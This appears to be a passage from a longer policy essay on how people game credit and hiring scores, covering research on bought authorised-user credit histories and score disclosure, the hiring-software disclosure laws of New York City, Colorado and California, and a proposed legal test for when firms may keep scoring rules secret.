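Suppose a lender refuses a borrower because of late payments and a balance close to her card's limit. She can pay her bills on time and reduce her debt. She can also pay a stranger to add her to an old credit card, whose clean record then appears in her file. Or she can open more cards and spread her debt over them, so she uses a smaller share of her total limit. In *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (2018), Kleinberg and Raghavan work out when a scoring rule can make the first response, paying on time and reducing debt, the most worthwhile.

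In Kleinberg and Raghavan's model, an applicant has a limited amount of effort, which can stand for both time and money. The firm sees her inputs but not what she did to change them. It chooses the weights, and she then uses her effort however raises her score most. They illustrate this with a student who can study, cheat on a test or copy homework. The table applies their numbers to Denise, on the assumption for now that the stranger's card improves only her payment record.

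| One unit of effort spent on | Gain in payment record | Gain in share of limit used | Score gain, weights 50% and 50% | Score gain, weights 80% and 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paying on time and reducing debt | 2 | 2 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| A place on a stranger's card | 3 | 0 | 1.5 | 2.4 |
| Spreading debt over more cards | 0 | 3 | 1.5 | 0.6 |

If the two inputs have equal weight, Denise does best by paying on time and reducing her debt. If the payment record counts for 80% of the score, she does best by buying a place on the card. Each trick is the most efficient way to raise one input, but better borrowing raises both, so the firm can make better borrowing her best choice by giving neither input more than two thirds of the weight. With a simpler score that used only the payment record, her best choice would be to buy the place on the card.

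This works as long as Denise cannot do at least as well on every input with less total effort than better borrowing takes. One unit of better borrowing gives her 2 points on each input. To match that with the two tricks, she would need two thirds of a unit of each, or one and a third units in total, which is more effort. If each trick gained 5 points per unit, she would need only 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8 units, and no weights could make better borrowing her best choice.

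Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that this condition determines whether a rule can reward the effort the firm wants, even if extra effort brings diminishing returns. They also prove that if a more complicated rule can reward that effort without ever penalising a better input, then some weighted sum can too. At least in this model, a lender therefore can't defend an opaque formula by saying that it needs the complexity to encourage good borrowing.

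The result assumes that applicants know the weights. If Denise believes that the payment record counts for 80% when it counts for 50%, she will buy the place on the card, even though better borrowing would raise her score more. Applicants may also stop trying to raise their scores once they expect to pass. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) extends the analysis to applicants who stop early and to those who only partly understand the rule.

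A real bought account is a bigger problem than the one in the table because it can improve several inputs at once. If it raised both of Denise's inputs by 3 points, she could match one unit of better borrowing with two thirds of a unit of account buying, and changing the weights on the two inputs would not prevent this. The firm would have to treat accounts that belong to other people as a separate input.

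### Renting a stranger's credit history

US card holders can name an authorised user, who may spend on the card but is not liable for the debt. The account's full history then appears in the user's credit file, including years before the user was added. Couples use this arrangement, as do parents who want to help their children build a credit record. In *Credit Where None is Due?* (2010), Federal Reserve economists Avery, Brevoort and Canner found such accounts in 35% of 232,467 credit files from 2003.

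Around 2007, companies began to sell authorized-user places on strangers' credit cards. Buyers paid $1,000 to $2,000, and a cardholder could earn about $200 a month. Buyers received neither the card nor its number, so they gained only the account's history. They didn't need to know the scoring formula, only that an old account with a good record helps.

Avery and colleagues built their own credit score because they had no access to the commercial formulas. It ranks people from 0 to 100, and one point corresponds to roughly five points on the FICO scale. They then added to every file an almost ideal account with a $15,000 limit, a $1 balance and 16 years of perfect payments.

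| Borrowers | Average score before | Average gain |
|---|---|---|
| All | 50.0 | 6.9 |
| Oldest account less than two years old | 37.9 | 22.4 |
| At most two accounts of their own | 44.6 | 19.4 |
| Two or more late payments in the past two years | 11.3 | 5.8 |

For people with short histories, the account added about 110 FICO points. It moved 27% of subprime borrowers, those with the weakest scores, into the next class up, but only 8% of subprime borrowers who had repeatedly paid late. Buying a history therefore works best for people lenders know little about, and much less well for people with clearly bad records. These figures are close to the most a buyer could gain, since few accounts on sale would be this good. Avery and colleagues could not tell how many people bought such an account.

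Authorised-user accounts were a reasonable proxy for creditworthiness until people started to buy access to them. People who had one averaged 784 on VantageScore, a rival to FICO that ignores these accounts, while other people averaged 729. So they were better at managing their own debts, perhaps because they belonged to households with sound finances. A stranger who pays to be added to an account does not share the household's income or habits.

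Fair Isaac responded by giving authorised-user accounts less weight in its FICO score. In the Federal Reserve model, removing them entirely lowered a standard measure of how well the model sorts borrowers, on a scale from 0 to 100, only from 57.1 to 57.0. But for people with at most two accounts of their own it fell from 42.7 to 40.2, and the authorised users among them lost 5.2 points on average. The countermeasure thus does the most harm to people with little other credit history, including many who never paid to be added to an account.

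Excluding authorised users' accounts from credit scores also conflicts with a protection for spouses. In the 1970s, married women complained that they could not get credit because lenders had reported the couple's accounts in the husband's name alone. Since 1975, Regulation B has required lenders to report an account for a spouse who is an authorised user, and to consider that history when the spouse applies for credit. But lenders generally report all authorised users without saying which are spouses, so a scoring company can't exclude strangers added as authorised users without also excluding spouses.

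Avery and colleagues found that the protection matters less than it once did. Married women had as many accounts of their own as married men, about 17 each, and authorised-user accounts raised the scores of women who had them by only 0.56 points on average. A woman with no other credit history could still lose a lot without it. Lenders could reduce the conflict by marking which authorised users are spouses, though young people on a parent's card would lose some of the benefit. According to SavvyMoney's *What is Credit Piggybacking?*, a consumer guide, some card issuers have instead stopped reporting authorised users because of the trade, which removes the benefit for everyone on those cards.

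### Borrowers who see their score

Disclosure also seems to make some people pay on time. In June 2015 the student lender Sallie Mae began to show customers their FICO score on its website, together with the two main factors behind it. Homonoff, O'Brien and Sussman (2019), in *Does Knowing Your FICO Score Change Financial Behavior?*, used the launch for an experiment with 406,994 borrowers. About 90% of them, chosen at random, got quarterly emails saying that they could look up their score. The others could also look it up but got no emails. After two years, 31% of the first group and 19% of the second had looked up their score.

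After one year, 17.5% of borrowers without emails had recently been at least 30 days late on some account. The emails lowered this share by 0.7 percentage points and raised the average FICO score by 0.7 points, from about 676. These effects are small partly because most people who got the emails never looked at their score. If the whole effect came from people who looked only because of the emails, seeing the score page made them 9 percentage points less likely to pay late and raised their scores by about 8 points. Homonoff and colleagues found no sign that the emails worked without the score, for example by simply reminding people to pay.

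By the end of the second year, the effect on late payments was no longer statistically significant, but most of the gain in scores remained. Borrowers who started with scores between 600 and 638 responded most, and their late payments fell by 3.2 percentage points. Those with the lowest scores changed much less. Many were already more than 90 days behind, and knowing their score would not have given them the money to catch up.

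Among the 3,511 borrowers who answered a survey, those who had received emails were less likely to overestimate their score, but no better at identifying which actions improve creditworthiness. So they probably already knew that they should pay on time, and did so after learning that their standing was worse than they had thought. This is stronger evidence for showing people their score than for publishing the formula.

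Paying on time is a clear improvement. People can game the share of their credit limits that they use, but Homonoff and colleagues found no significant change in that share. However, the borrowers they studied already had a loan and were 25 on average. Someone whom a lender has just refused may be in more of a hurry, and more tempted by a company that sells account histories.

### Advice on getting a different result

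A reason for refusal does not tell Denise how much she has to change. Suppose she owes $1,800 on a card with a $2,000 limit. She could repay $300, apply again and get a second refusal for the same reason. In 2017, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed that decision-makers offer counterfactual explanations, which describe a small change in the applicant's data that would have changed the decision. Denise's lender could tell her, without publishing any weights, that it would have approved the loan if she had used no more than 30% of her limit.

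Such a statement can be true and still useless, for instance if the applicant would need to be ten years older. Ustun, Spangher and Liu therefore asked in 2019 whether applicants have recourse, meaning they can get a different decision by changing inputs they control. Their method searches for combinations of feasible changes that would alter the decision, and can show that some people have no such option. An auditor could use it to find applicants who receive a list of reasons but will be refused whatever they do.

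As with Lena's inquiries in Germany, a change that Denise can make may not help her repay. She can get her balance down to 30% of her limit by repaying $1,200, which leaves her with less debt and lower monthly bills. She can also reach 30% by having the card company raise her limit to $6,000, but then she owes as much as before. The lender's advice covers both options. Advice to repay $1,200 would cover only the one that improves her finances.

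Software that looks for the easiest change will often suggest changing a proxy, because proxies tend to be easy to alter. A lender can set its software to suggest only productive inputs and to describe them as actions. It has less freedom with the reasons it must give by law, because these must be the principal reasons for the refusal. If Denise was refused mainly because her credit history was short, the lender has to say so, even though the fastest way for her to fix that is to buy someone else's history.

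Advice can also go out of date. If thousands of applicants raise their credit limits, the lender will probably give less weight to the share of available credit used, and later applicants who follow the advice will not benefit. A lender could promise to honour its advice for, say, a year. This would cost it little if the advice was to repay debt, because the people who reapplied would be safer borrowers, but if the advice was to change a proxy for risk, such as a credit limit, the lender would have to approve people who were as risky as before.

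### Showing the odds before an application

Some lenders tell people before they apply whether they are likely to be approved, based on a preliminary check of their credit file that does not lower their score. This helps people avoid pointless applications without revealing the rule, although they could still learn something about it by changing one input and checking again.

As of 15 March 2023, American Express, Capital One and Discover offered a preapproval tool for their credit cards, while Citi, Chase and PNC did not. Wang, Huang and Singh (2025), in *Algorithmic Lending, Competition, and Strategic Provision of Preapproval Tools*, argue that competition can explain this difference even when the tool costs nothing and the lenders are otherwise identical.

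Wang's dissertation contains a longer version of their model. Two lenders offer the same loan, and each decides whether to show the odds and then sets an interest rate. People apply to the cheapest lender that they think will accept them. The table applies the model's formulas to 1,000 people who each want to borrow $1,000. Of these, 700 would repay. Each lender's software correctly classifies 80% of the 1,000 people, and without a tool, people guess a lender's decision correctly 80% of the time. The law caps interest at 50%.

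| Who shows the odds | Profit of lender A | Profit of lender B | Lowest interest rate either would charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | $39,000 | $39,000 | 19% |
| Only A | $48,800 | $39,000 | 19% |
| Both | $8,000 | $8,000 | 12% |

If both lenders show the odds, the people whom both would accept know it and choose the cheaper offer. Most of them are good borrowers, so the lenders undercut each other to win them. If only A shows the odds, some good borrowers wrongly think B would refuse them and go to A even if it charges more. A can then keep its rate high, which also lets B charge more. Once A has a tool, B would lose $31,000 by introducing its own. With these numbers, both lenders would choose to show the odds only if their software was barely better than chance or worse, right less than about 52% of the time.

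A law could require both lenders to show the odds, which is the best outcome for borrowers for a given accuracy of the software. But Wang, Huang and Singh warn that such a law could weaken the incentive to improve the software. Under such a law, if both lenders' software became right 90% of the time instead of 80%, each lender's profit would fall from $8,000 to $4,500, because they would agree more often on who the good borrowers were and compete harder for them. If only A showed the odds, the same improvement would raise A's profit to $59,700 and B's to about $47,800.

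How much this matters depends on how lenders respond, which the model does not measure. The comparison assumes that both lenders improve together, but a lender that got ahead of its rival might still gain. Lenders also charge higher interest rates when one of them keeps its odds secret, so borrowers would have to lose a good deal from less accurate software before they were worse off than under secrecy.

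## Disclosure duties for hiring tools in New York City and Colorado

US lenders must give reasons when they refuse someone, but most employers don't have to, and a rejected job applicant usually gets a short email with no explanation. New York City and Colorado have passed disclosure laws for hiring software. Maria, the bookkeeper who scored 38 points against a cut-off of 45, should learn something under either law, but at different stages of her application.

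### What a New York employer must disclose

New York City has enforced Local Law 144 since July 2023. An employer may use a hiring tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year, and the employer must publish a summary of the results. The employer must also notify applicants who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool. The notice must name the job qualifications and characteristics the tool will assess. Applicants can also check the employer's website or write to the employer to find out what type of data the tool collects, where the data come from and how long the employer keeps them.

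Maria might read that the software assesses bookkeeping training, work experience and fit with the job description. She would not see the weights or the cut-off, but "fit with the job description" could lead her to copy the advertisement's terms. Ten business days give her enough time for this kind of gaming but not for a two-month course, so the notice can help her improve her qualifications only if she remembers it when she next looks for a job. If the firm refuses her, this law does not require it to explain the decision or disclose her score.

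The audit summary compares the success rates of men and women, and of racial and ethnic groups. Each group's impact ratio is its success rate divided by that of the most successful group. If 40% of men and 30% of women pass, the women's impact ratio is 0.75. US regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination.

For tools that produce a score, New York City's rules base the impact ratio on the share of each group that scores above the median, which can hide differences at the employer's cut-off. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median, so the impact ratio is 1. If the firm interviews only the top 30 applicants, and these are 20 men and 10 women, women are half as likely as men to get an interview. The audit summary also doesn't have to show whether the score predicts good work.

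### Few published audits

For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators looked for these disclosures as a job seeker would. Of 391 employers, 18 (about 5%) had posted an audit and 13 (about 3%) had posted a notice.

Despite these numbers, the other employers may not have broken the law. An employer may send the notice by post or email, where the students would not have found it. Many employers may also use no tool that the law covers. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions. Each employer judges this for itself and need not tell anyone if it decides that the law doesn't apply. An outsider who finds no audit therefore can't tell whether a firm has no covered tool or is ignoring the law. Wright and colleagues call this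 null compliance.

Nearly all the audits they found reported ratios above 0.8. The tools may be that fair, but an employer whose audit goes badly also has good reason to drop the tool or conclude that the law never covered it. The published audits are therefore weak evidence about tools without one.

*Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025), the state comptroller's audit of the city department responsible, suggests that lax enforcement is also to blame. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. The department relied on complaints and had received only two. When the auditors called the city's hotline about hiring tools, three quarters of their calls did not reach the right department.

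Complaints are a poor way to find missing notices, because an applicant who gets no notice has little reason to think that software scored her. The fines are also small, at up to $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for later ones. On this evidence, an applicant who was denied an interview because of her score would probably never learn about the score.

### Applicants who know only that AI will assess them

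A notice can affect applicants even if it doesn't list the tool's inputs. In *AI assessment changes human behavior* (2025), Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse report twelve studies, with 13,342 participants, comparing how people present themselves to AI and human assessors. People who expected an AI assessor emphasised their analytical qualities and played down their intuition and emotions. The researchers attribute this to a common belief that AI prioritises analytical qualities, which may not be true of the tool that scores the applicants.

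Suppose a firm has one interview left to offer, and its software scores how analytical the applicants' written answers are. Paul would score 72 and Nina 66 if they wrote for a human reader. After a notice that the firm uses AI, Nina rewrites her answers and gains 10 points, while Paul changes nothing. Nina gets the interview with 76 points, although neither is better at the job than before. If both had gained 10 points, Paul would still have come first.

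The reverse would happen at a firm that hires for customer service and scores warmth, because Nina would hide a quality the firm wants and lose points she deserved. Many of the Kenyan phone users who did not see the formula made the same kind of mistake. Naming the inputs would correct Nina's guess, but it would also make gaming easier. A bare notice changes what applicants write without telling them what to improve, and it can make a rule less accurate if the firm fitted it to answers written for human readers.

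It is uncertain how much this matters in real hiring. A more analytical tone will hardly change a score based on work history, and none of Maria's three inputs depends on her tone. An applicant who already assumes software will read her résumé learns nothing from the notice.

### What Colorado adds after a refusal

Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027, in lending, housing and public benefits as well as hiring. It requires less disclosure before a decision than New York does. Employers must tell applicants that they use screening software and how to get more information, but they can do this with a prominent notice near the application form. The notice doesn't have to name any qualifications or characteristics.

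The main disclosure comes after a refusal. Within 30 days, the firm must explain in plain language what it decided, what part the software played and what rights Maria has. If she asks, it must also give her the software's name, version and developer, and the types, categories and sources of the personal data used, as far as the developer has supplied these details. The attorney general's rules give the firm 15 days to answer her request, according to *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026), a newsletter for recruiters.

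Maria might learn that the software used her education, employment history and résumé text, all taken from her application. This would not tell her the specific inputs, because "résumé text" could refer to terms from the advertisement or equally to spelling or layout. The statute does not require the firm to disclose any weights.

The attorney general's first draft of the rules, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), went further. It would have required employers to state the principal reasons for a refusal and, if a score was among them, to give that score. One example gives a risk score of 82 out of 100 without the threshold that the applicant failed to meet. Another describes an employer that gives the software's score the same weight as its interviewers' scores. That description would tell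 the applicant how much the score counted in the decision, but not how much each input counted in the score. The department revised this draft before adopting the rules on 19 November, so these details show how far the state considered going but may not match what employers must now disclose.

A list of reasons would be more useful to Maria than her score. She lost 20 points on courses, 12 on the advertisement's terms and none on her years in the last job. If the firm ranks its reasons by points lost, courses come first, and she now has time to take one before applying elsewhere. But under the draft, "credit score and length of employment" is specific enough, so a firm could probably write "training and résumé content" without telling her what in her résumé lost points.

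The draft also calls for employers to identify any inference behind a refusal, such as a guess about an applicant's social class from her address and past jobs. If software first estimates reliability from years in the last job, the employer would have an inference to report. The bookkeeping rule adds those years directly to the score, which has the same effect on the applicant but arguably involves no inference.

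Colorado's law also lets Maria act on what she learns. She can have errors in her data corrected, such as a second course that the software overlooked, but she can't demand that the firm correct the score itself. She can also ask for a human review, which the firm must offer where commercially reasonable. Staney reports that the firm has 10 days to confirm such a request and 45 to finish the review, and that it may not use AI in the review. If the reviewer adds the missing course and the job is still open, Maria should get her interview.

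It is unclear how well Colorado will enforce these duties. Only the attorney general can bring a case, and until 2030 most firms will first get 60 days to fix a violation. The Colorado General Assembly gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for the first year of this work, expecting it to pay for two fifths of a full-time post. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the US Chamber of Commerce, quotes the department as saying it will concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations". The Chamber objects that this promise is not binding, and wants the first obligations to start at least twelve months after the final rules are published. According to Staney, the rules were not yet final as of early December. A court order in a challenge by the AI company xAI also bars the state from enforcing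 the law until two weeks after the judge's ruling.

### When a score counts as an influence

New York employers can often avoid Local Law 144 by giving the score no more weight than another criterion. Colorado's law is harder to avoid because it covers software whose output affects a decision and is more than a trivial factor in it. Under the adopted rules, as Staney describes them, the state presumes that a score had this influence if the employer looked at it before or during the decision.

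California's new regulations on automated decisions, which also apply from 1 January 2027, are much narrower. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) explains in *A view from DC* that they cover only decisions a business makes without human involvement. A person counts as involved if she knows how to interpret the output, reviews it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. Smaller businesses are mostly exempt, whereas Colorado's rules apply to businesses of any size. The table applies the three jurisdictions' tests to a firm large enough to be subject to all of them.

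| How the firm uses Maria's score | New York City | Colorado | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software refuses everyone below 45 and nobody reads their résumés | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| A recruiter gives the score and her own rating equal weight | Not covered | Presumed covered | Not covered if she can interpret and overrule the score |
| A recruiter studies every résumé, decides for herself and also sees the score | Not covered | Presumed covered, but the firm can probably rebut this | Not covered if she can interpret and overrule the score |

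To rebut the presumption in Colorado, a firm can offer evidence that the person who decided independently analysed substantial other information and had the time, expertise and authority to do so. Cases in which the firm decided against the software's output also count in its favour. An employer that simply hires the first name on a ranked list has no such evidence.

This evidence is expensive to produce. If 500 people apply and a recruiter spends five minutes on each résumé, the review takes about 42 hours, and the firm bought the software to avoid that work. Many firms will probably find it cheaper to send the disclosures. The Chamber wants the attorney general to narrow the presumption because it considers the presumption broader than the statute.

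Where California's regulations apply, applicants learn more before the decision than they would in Colorado. The business must tell them beforehand which categories of personal information affect the software's output, what kind of output it produces, and whether that output is the only factor in the decision. After the decision, applicants can ask how the software processed their data, including its parameters and the specific output. "Parameters" could be read to include weights, so this might be the only one of the three laws that entitles Maria to them. But she can use this right only if no human was properly involved in refusing her.

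### What employers can withhold

Colorado employers do not have to disclose trade secrets, but they must tell the applicant that they have withheld something. They need not first give the secret to a court or regulator, whereas an EU credit bureau must do so when someone disputes its explanation. The August draft was stricter towards software developers, who would have to name the legal basis for withholding information and still give employers enough to meet their own duties. Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions* (2026), a law firm's guide to that draft, warns that an employer could not use a tool whose vendor can't produce the principal reasons for an individual result.

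The statute does not require the employer to disclose source code, model weights or other trade secrets, even to the person who carries out a human review. That reviewer need only understand the principal factors behind the output. If the vendor withholds the weights, she may be unable to check whether the software added up an applicant's points correctly, though she can still read the résumé.

Colorado's law allows secrecy where disclosure would compromise programs that the law requires, such as those against fraud, money laundering and cyberattacks, but it has no general exception for information that applicants could use to game a rule. It also excludes fraud-prevention technology, including identity checks, from the decisions it covers. An employer can therefore keep secret how it detects a false identity. The points for copied terms are harder to fit under these fraud provisions, because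 copying words from an advertisement is not fraud.

The employer could still call those points a trade secret, since the input predicts good work only while applicants don't know about it. The statute does not require the employer to prove that disclosure would lead to gaming or that the gaming would do harm. California also exempts trade secrets, along with information whose disclosure would weaken a business's ability to resist "malicious, deceptive, fraudulent, or illegal actions" directed at it. "Deceptive" might cover listing a course the applicant never took, but it would hardly cover an accurate résumé that uses the job advertisement's wording.

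### Applicants' scores as consumer reports

Some job applicants are trying to get more information under a much older law, the federal Fair Credit Reporting Act, which makes US lenders name the credit bureau they used. In January 2026, Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik sued Eightfold, whose software scores applicants for large employers, in a California state court. They argue that its scores are consumer reports under the act, and they also rely on a similar California statute.

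The federal Act covers reports on a person's character or personal characteristics that a company supplies for employment decisions. An employer must tell the applicant about such a report and get her written permission before ordering it. Before rejecting her because of the report, the employer must give her a copy and a summary of her rights. She can make the company that supplied it investigate anything she disputes. If Maria's score came from an outside company and the Act applied, she could point out the missing course while the firm was still deciding. She could also sue for damages herself, which Colorado's law would not let her do, even if she complained to the state's attorney general.

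The suit depends on whether Eightfold reports on people or merely supplies software. A credit bureau gathers facts about people from many sources and passes them on to others, whereas a company that sells spreadsheets does not become a credit bureau because an employer uses them to rank applicants. The plaintiffs say that Eightfold draws on a large store of data outside the application. Eightfold says that it uses data that applicants chose to share or its customers provided, and that it does not scrape social media. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau took a view close to the plaintiffs' in an October 2024 circular on algorithmic scores for workers, but withdrew it in May 2025 along with its guidance on credit refusals.

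Even if the plaintiffs won, the Act would not require anyone to publish the scoring rule's weights, and a reporting company could still leave "risk scores or predictors" out of the file it gives a person on request. Maria would have to rely on the employer's copy of the report to see her score. If the employer had built the software itself, as the bookkeeping firm did, no outside company would have reported on her, so the Act would not cover her, though Colorado's law still would.

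## A proposed legal test for secrecy justified by gaming

Colorado's law lets an employer withhold the points for copied terms as a trade secret without proving that applicants would game them. In a 2026 article on algorithmic opacity, Cofone and Strandburg instead propose that a firm should have to justify secrecy, and explain more when the errors its rule makes are more suspicious. Their proposal responds to a dispute between scholars who think people are owed reasons and a chance to contest a decision, and others who think secrecy protects accuracy and honest applicants.

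### Reasons and a chance to reply

US government agencies must give people notice of a decision and an opportunity to be heard (Citron, 2008, *Technological Due Process*). Software can undermine both. Citron and Pasquale (2014), in *The Scored Society*, describe automated benefits systems that cut people's payments without explanation, largely because the developers had not programmed the software to record the facts and rules behind each decision.

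They want similar protection against private scores. The US Constitution doesn't require it, because credit bureaus are not part of the state, but a score can determine whether someone gets a loan, a job or a home. A low credit score can also help cause the default it predicts, because the borrower has to pay more interest.

Under their proposals, the Federal Trade Commission, a US consumer protection agency, would test scoring systems for bias and errors, with access to the data, the source code and the programmers' notes. A scored person would see the data about her and a record of the inferences behind her score. She could also test how a decision would affect her score before making it. In their example, a woman with an overdue bill can pay it now with an expensive payday loan or later with wages from overtime. She may take the loan if waiting would lower her score by 100 points, but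 she will probably wait if it would lower her score by only five.

A right to contest a decision may not include a right to contest the rule behind it. In State v. Loomis, the defence objected that nobody could verify the accuracy of a risk score the judge had considered at sentencing. According to *How to Argue with an Algorithm* (Washington, 2017), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed the score because the defendant had seen the assessment and could challenge it. Seeing an assessment helps a defendant find a wrong entry, but it doesn't help him show that the formula gives a correct entry too much weight.

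Citron and Pasquale concede that gaming can happen. If everyone learned that four credit accounts were ideal, the people most desperate for a loan might be the most likely to open or close accounts to reach four. But they see little evidence of gaming in credit, where they think the inputs are hard to fake. People can pay to be added to a stranger's credit card account to improve their own score, which suggests that Citron and Pasquale were too confident. They would let a firm keep its formula from the public if it could prove that disclosure does harm, but not from the regulator or from experts sworn to confidentiality.

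### Accuracy and honest applicants

Bambauer and Zarsky's *The Algorithm Game* (2018) takes gaming more seriously. It describes four strategies, which Cofone and Strandburg summarise. For example, suppose airport police search travellers who buy their tickets with cash at the last minute. A drug smuggler who learns this can travel by road (avoidance) or book two weeks ahead with a credit card (altered conduct). He can send many innocent people who fit the pattern, so that the police waste their searches (obfuscation), or hack the airline's records (altered input).

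Bambauer and Zarsky also observe that some people refuse to game a rule because they know that gaming harms others. Disclosure can hurt these people. If so many bookkeeping applicants copy terms that the firm raises its cut-off from 45 to 50, an honest applicant with 47 points loses her interview to someone less scrupulous. Secrecy protects her as long as the others cannot discover the rule. Bambauer and Zarsky accept that gaming sometimes makes decisions more accurate, such as when it lets attentive applicants stand out, but they consider this rare.

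### Conditions for harmful gaming

In 2019 Cofone and Strandburg replied that disclosure leads to harmful gaming only in a narrow range of cases. All of the following must be true:

- The rule relies on inputs that are only loosely connected to what the firm wants to know.
- The disclosure concerns inputs that applicants can change.
- The changes are worth their cost, including the cost of making several together.
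- The changes raise the score without making the applicant more deserving of a good decision.

They would discount the gaming argument if any of these conditions fails. Even if all of them hold, disclosure may do more good than harm, or the firm may be able to find a better input. In their example, a software company screens applicants by the computer magazines they subscribe to. If it used grades in software engineering classes instead and disclosed this, applicants would have a reason to study.

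The conditions give different answers for the three inputs of the bookkeeping rule.

| Input | Can applicants change it in time? | Is the change worth its cost? | Does quality stay the same? | Gaming argument |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Courses completed | Yes, in two months | Often | No, it rises | Fails |
| Terms from the advertisement | Yes, in five minutes | Yes | Yes | Holds |
| Years in the last job | No | | | Fails |

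Even copying terms can be harmless under the last condition. Ruth, a good bookkeeper who returned to work a year ago after raising children, has completed three courses and happens to use two of the advertisement's terms. She scores 30 + 8 + 5 = 43 and gets no interview. Copying one more term would not improve her bookkeeping, but it would raise her score to 47 and get her an interview she should have had anyway. Cofone and Strandburg call this error correction and do not count it as gaming. They make the same argument for applicants who change the name on a résumé to escape a rule that has learned racial or gender bias.

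### The firm as an agent of the public

The 2026 article argues against letting firms apply these conditions to their own rules and decide what is safe to disclose, because this creates a principal-agent problem. Such a problem arises when someone who acts on another's behalf has different interests and the other cannot watch closely. The article extends the idea from government bodies to private employers, lenders and landlords, on the grounds that anti-discrimination and consumer protection laws give them duties to the public.

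An employer with more good applicants than jobs loses almost nothing when its software rejects a qualified person, though that person may miss out on a job. A bad hire is expensive and embarrassing, so the employer has reason to spend money on avoiding one and to neglect wrongful rejections. The article's most extreme example is PredPol, software that predicts where crimes will occur. Between 99.4% and 99.9% of its predictions were false alarms, depending on the type of crime. Police departments complain when such software misses a crime, but the people it wrongly flags have no say in whether the police buy it.

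Secrecy hides this kind of neglect. No firm would argue in court that it needs secrecy because it skimped on accuracy, but it can cite gaming as a respectable reason.

Many firms would deny that they are agents of the public and say that they owe it only obedience to the law. The article leaves the exact scope of these duties open. But the case for outside checks holds whether or not firms are agents of the public, because applicants cannot see the errors that harm them and the firm can ignore that harm.

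### What the errors suggest

The proposed test begins with what the article calls an error profile, which gives the share of qualified applicants the rule rejects (false negatives) and the share of unqualified applicants it accepts (false positives), both overall and for each important group. Because these figures don't help applicants game the rule, the proposal would require them for every socially important decision, along with the share of each group that succeeds. A firm that cannot produce an error profile fails the minimum standard.

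The next step is to infer from the errors whether the firm has probably neglected its duties and how far to believe its claims about gaming.

| Errors | Likely neglect or bias? | The firm's gaming argument |
|---|---|---|
| Few, in every group | No | Usually weak, because an accurate score is hard to game |
| Many of both kinds | Yes, unless a better rule would cost too much | Not credible |
| A moderate number, similar across groups and kinds | Unclear | The firm must explain why gaming is likelier than error correction |
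| A moderate number, mostly false negatives | Yes, unless society has reason to prefer them | More plausible, since the firm has avoided false positives |
| A moderate number, mostly false positives | Yes, unless society has reason to prefer them | Suspicious, since gaming only adds errors the firm already tolerates |
| A moderate number, with one group worse off | Yes | Too weak to prevent disclosure at least to an overseer |

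A large difference between groups, or an unexplained excess of one kind of error, creates a rebuttable presumption in favour of further disclosure. The court or regulator assumes that something is wrong unless the firm shows otherwise, so applicants do not have to prove that the rule is biased, which they could hardly do without seeing it.

The article supports its view of accurate scores with the example of a charity that wants committed staff. A rule that requires five years of volunteering at ten hours a week makes few mistakes, and hardly anyone would volunteer that much just to meet it. A rule that requires ten hours in total is easy to game, but it would be inaccurate even if nobody gamed it.

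This reasoning is less reliable for rules that software has fitted to old data. The firm measures its errors while the rule is secret, and a proxy can predict well until applicants start to game it, as tailoring did on Freelancer. The article gives the example of a gang's hideout, which identifies members almost perfectly until the gang learns that the police are watching it, but describes such cases as rare. A program that selects inputs only because they predict well may select many of this kind, so a low error rate under secrecy should carry little weight. The four conditions from 2019, applied to each input, are a better guide.

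### Applying the test to a résumé-ranking tool

Suppose a large employer uses the bookkeeping rule to rank résumés. An audit finds that the rule wrongly rejects 10 of 100 qualified men and 30 of 100 qualified women. It also accepts 30 of 300 unqualified men and 30 of 300 unqualified women.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants rejected | 10 of 100 | 30 of 100 |
| Unqualified applicants accepted | 30 of 300 | 30 of 300 |
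| All errors | 40 of 400 (10%) | 60 of 400 (15%) |
| Accepted in total | 120 of 400 (30%) | 100 of 400 (25%) |

Women's acceptance rate is 0.83 times men's, so a comparison of acceptance rates would not trigger the usual warning, which applies below 0.8. Yet the tool is three times as likely to reject a qualified woman as a qualified man. The error profile shows this difference, and under the proposed test the presumption shifts the burden to the employer.

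The employer might explain that it had hired few women in the past and so could not fit the rule as well to women's careers. The court or regulator would then weigh the cost of better data against 20 extra wrongful rejections for every 100 qualified women. If the explanation fails, the employer has to disclose more, in stages. The article suggests a range of measures rather than a fixed list, but a reasonable order for this tool would divide the information by audience.

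| Information | Applicants and the public | Independent auditor or regulator |
|---|---|---|
| Errors and acceptance rates by group, and how the firm estimated them | Yes | Yes, with the underlying records |
| The outcome the score predicts, and the sources and make-up of the data | Yes | Yes |
| Points for courses and for years in the last job | Yes | Yes |
| Points for terms from the advertisement | No | Yes |
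| Source code | No | Yes, in confidence |

The auditor might find that years in the last job account for most of the difference, because more women than men, like Ruth, have recently returned from a career break. The employer could then count total years of experience instead.

Keeping the copied terms from applicants is defensible. The tool rejects 540 unqualified people and 40 qualified ones. If publishing the terms let one in ten of each pass, it would correct four errors and create 54 new ones. The article underestimates this problem when it says that, if errors are similar across groups and kinds, there is no general reason to expect more gaming than error correction. The tool makes both kinds of error at the same rate for men, 10%, yet it rejects 27 unqualified men for every qualified one. Corrections would outnumber new errors only if qualified applicants were far more likely than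 unqualified ones to use the information successfully.

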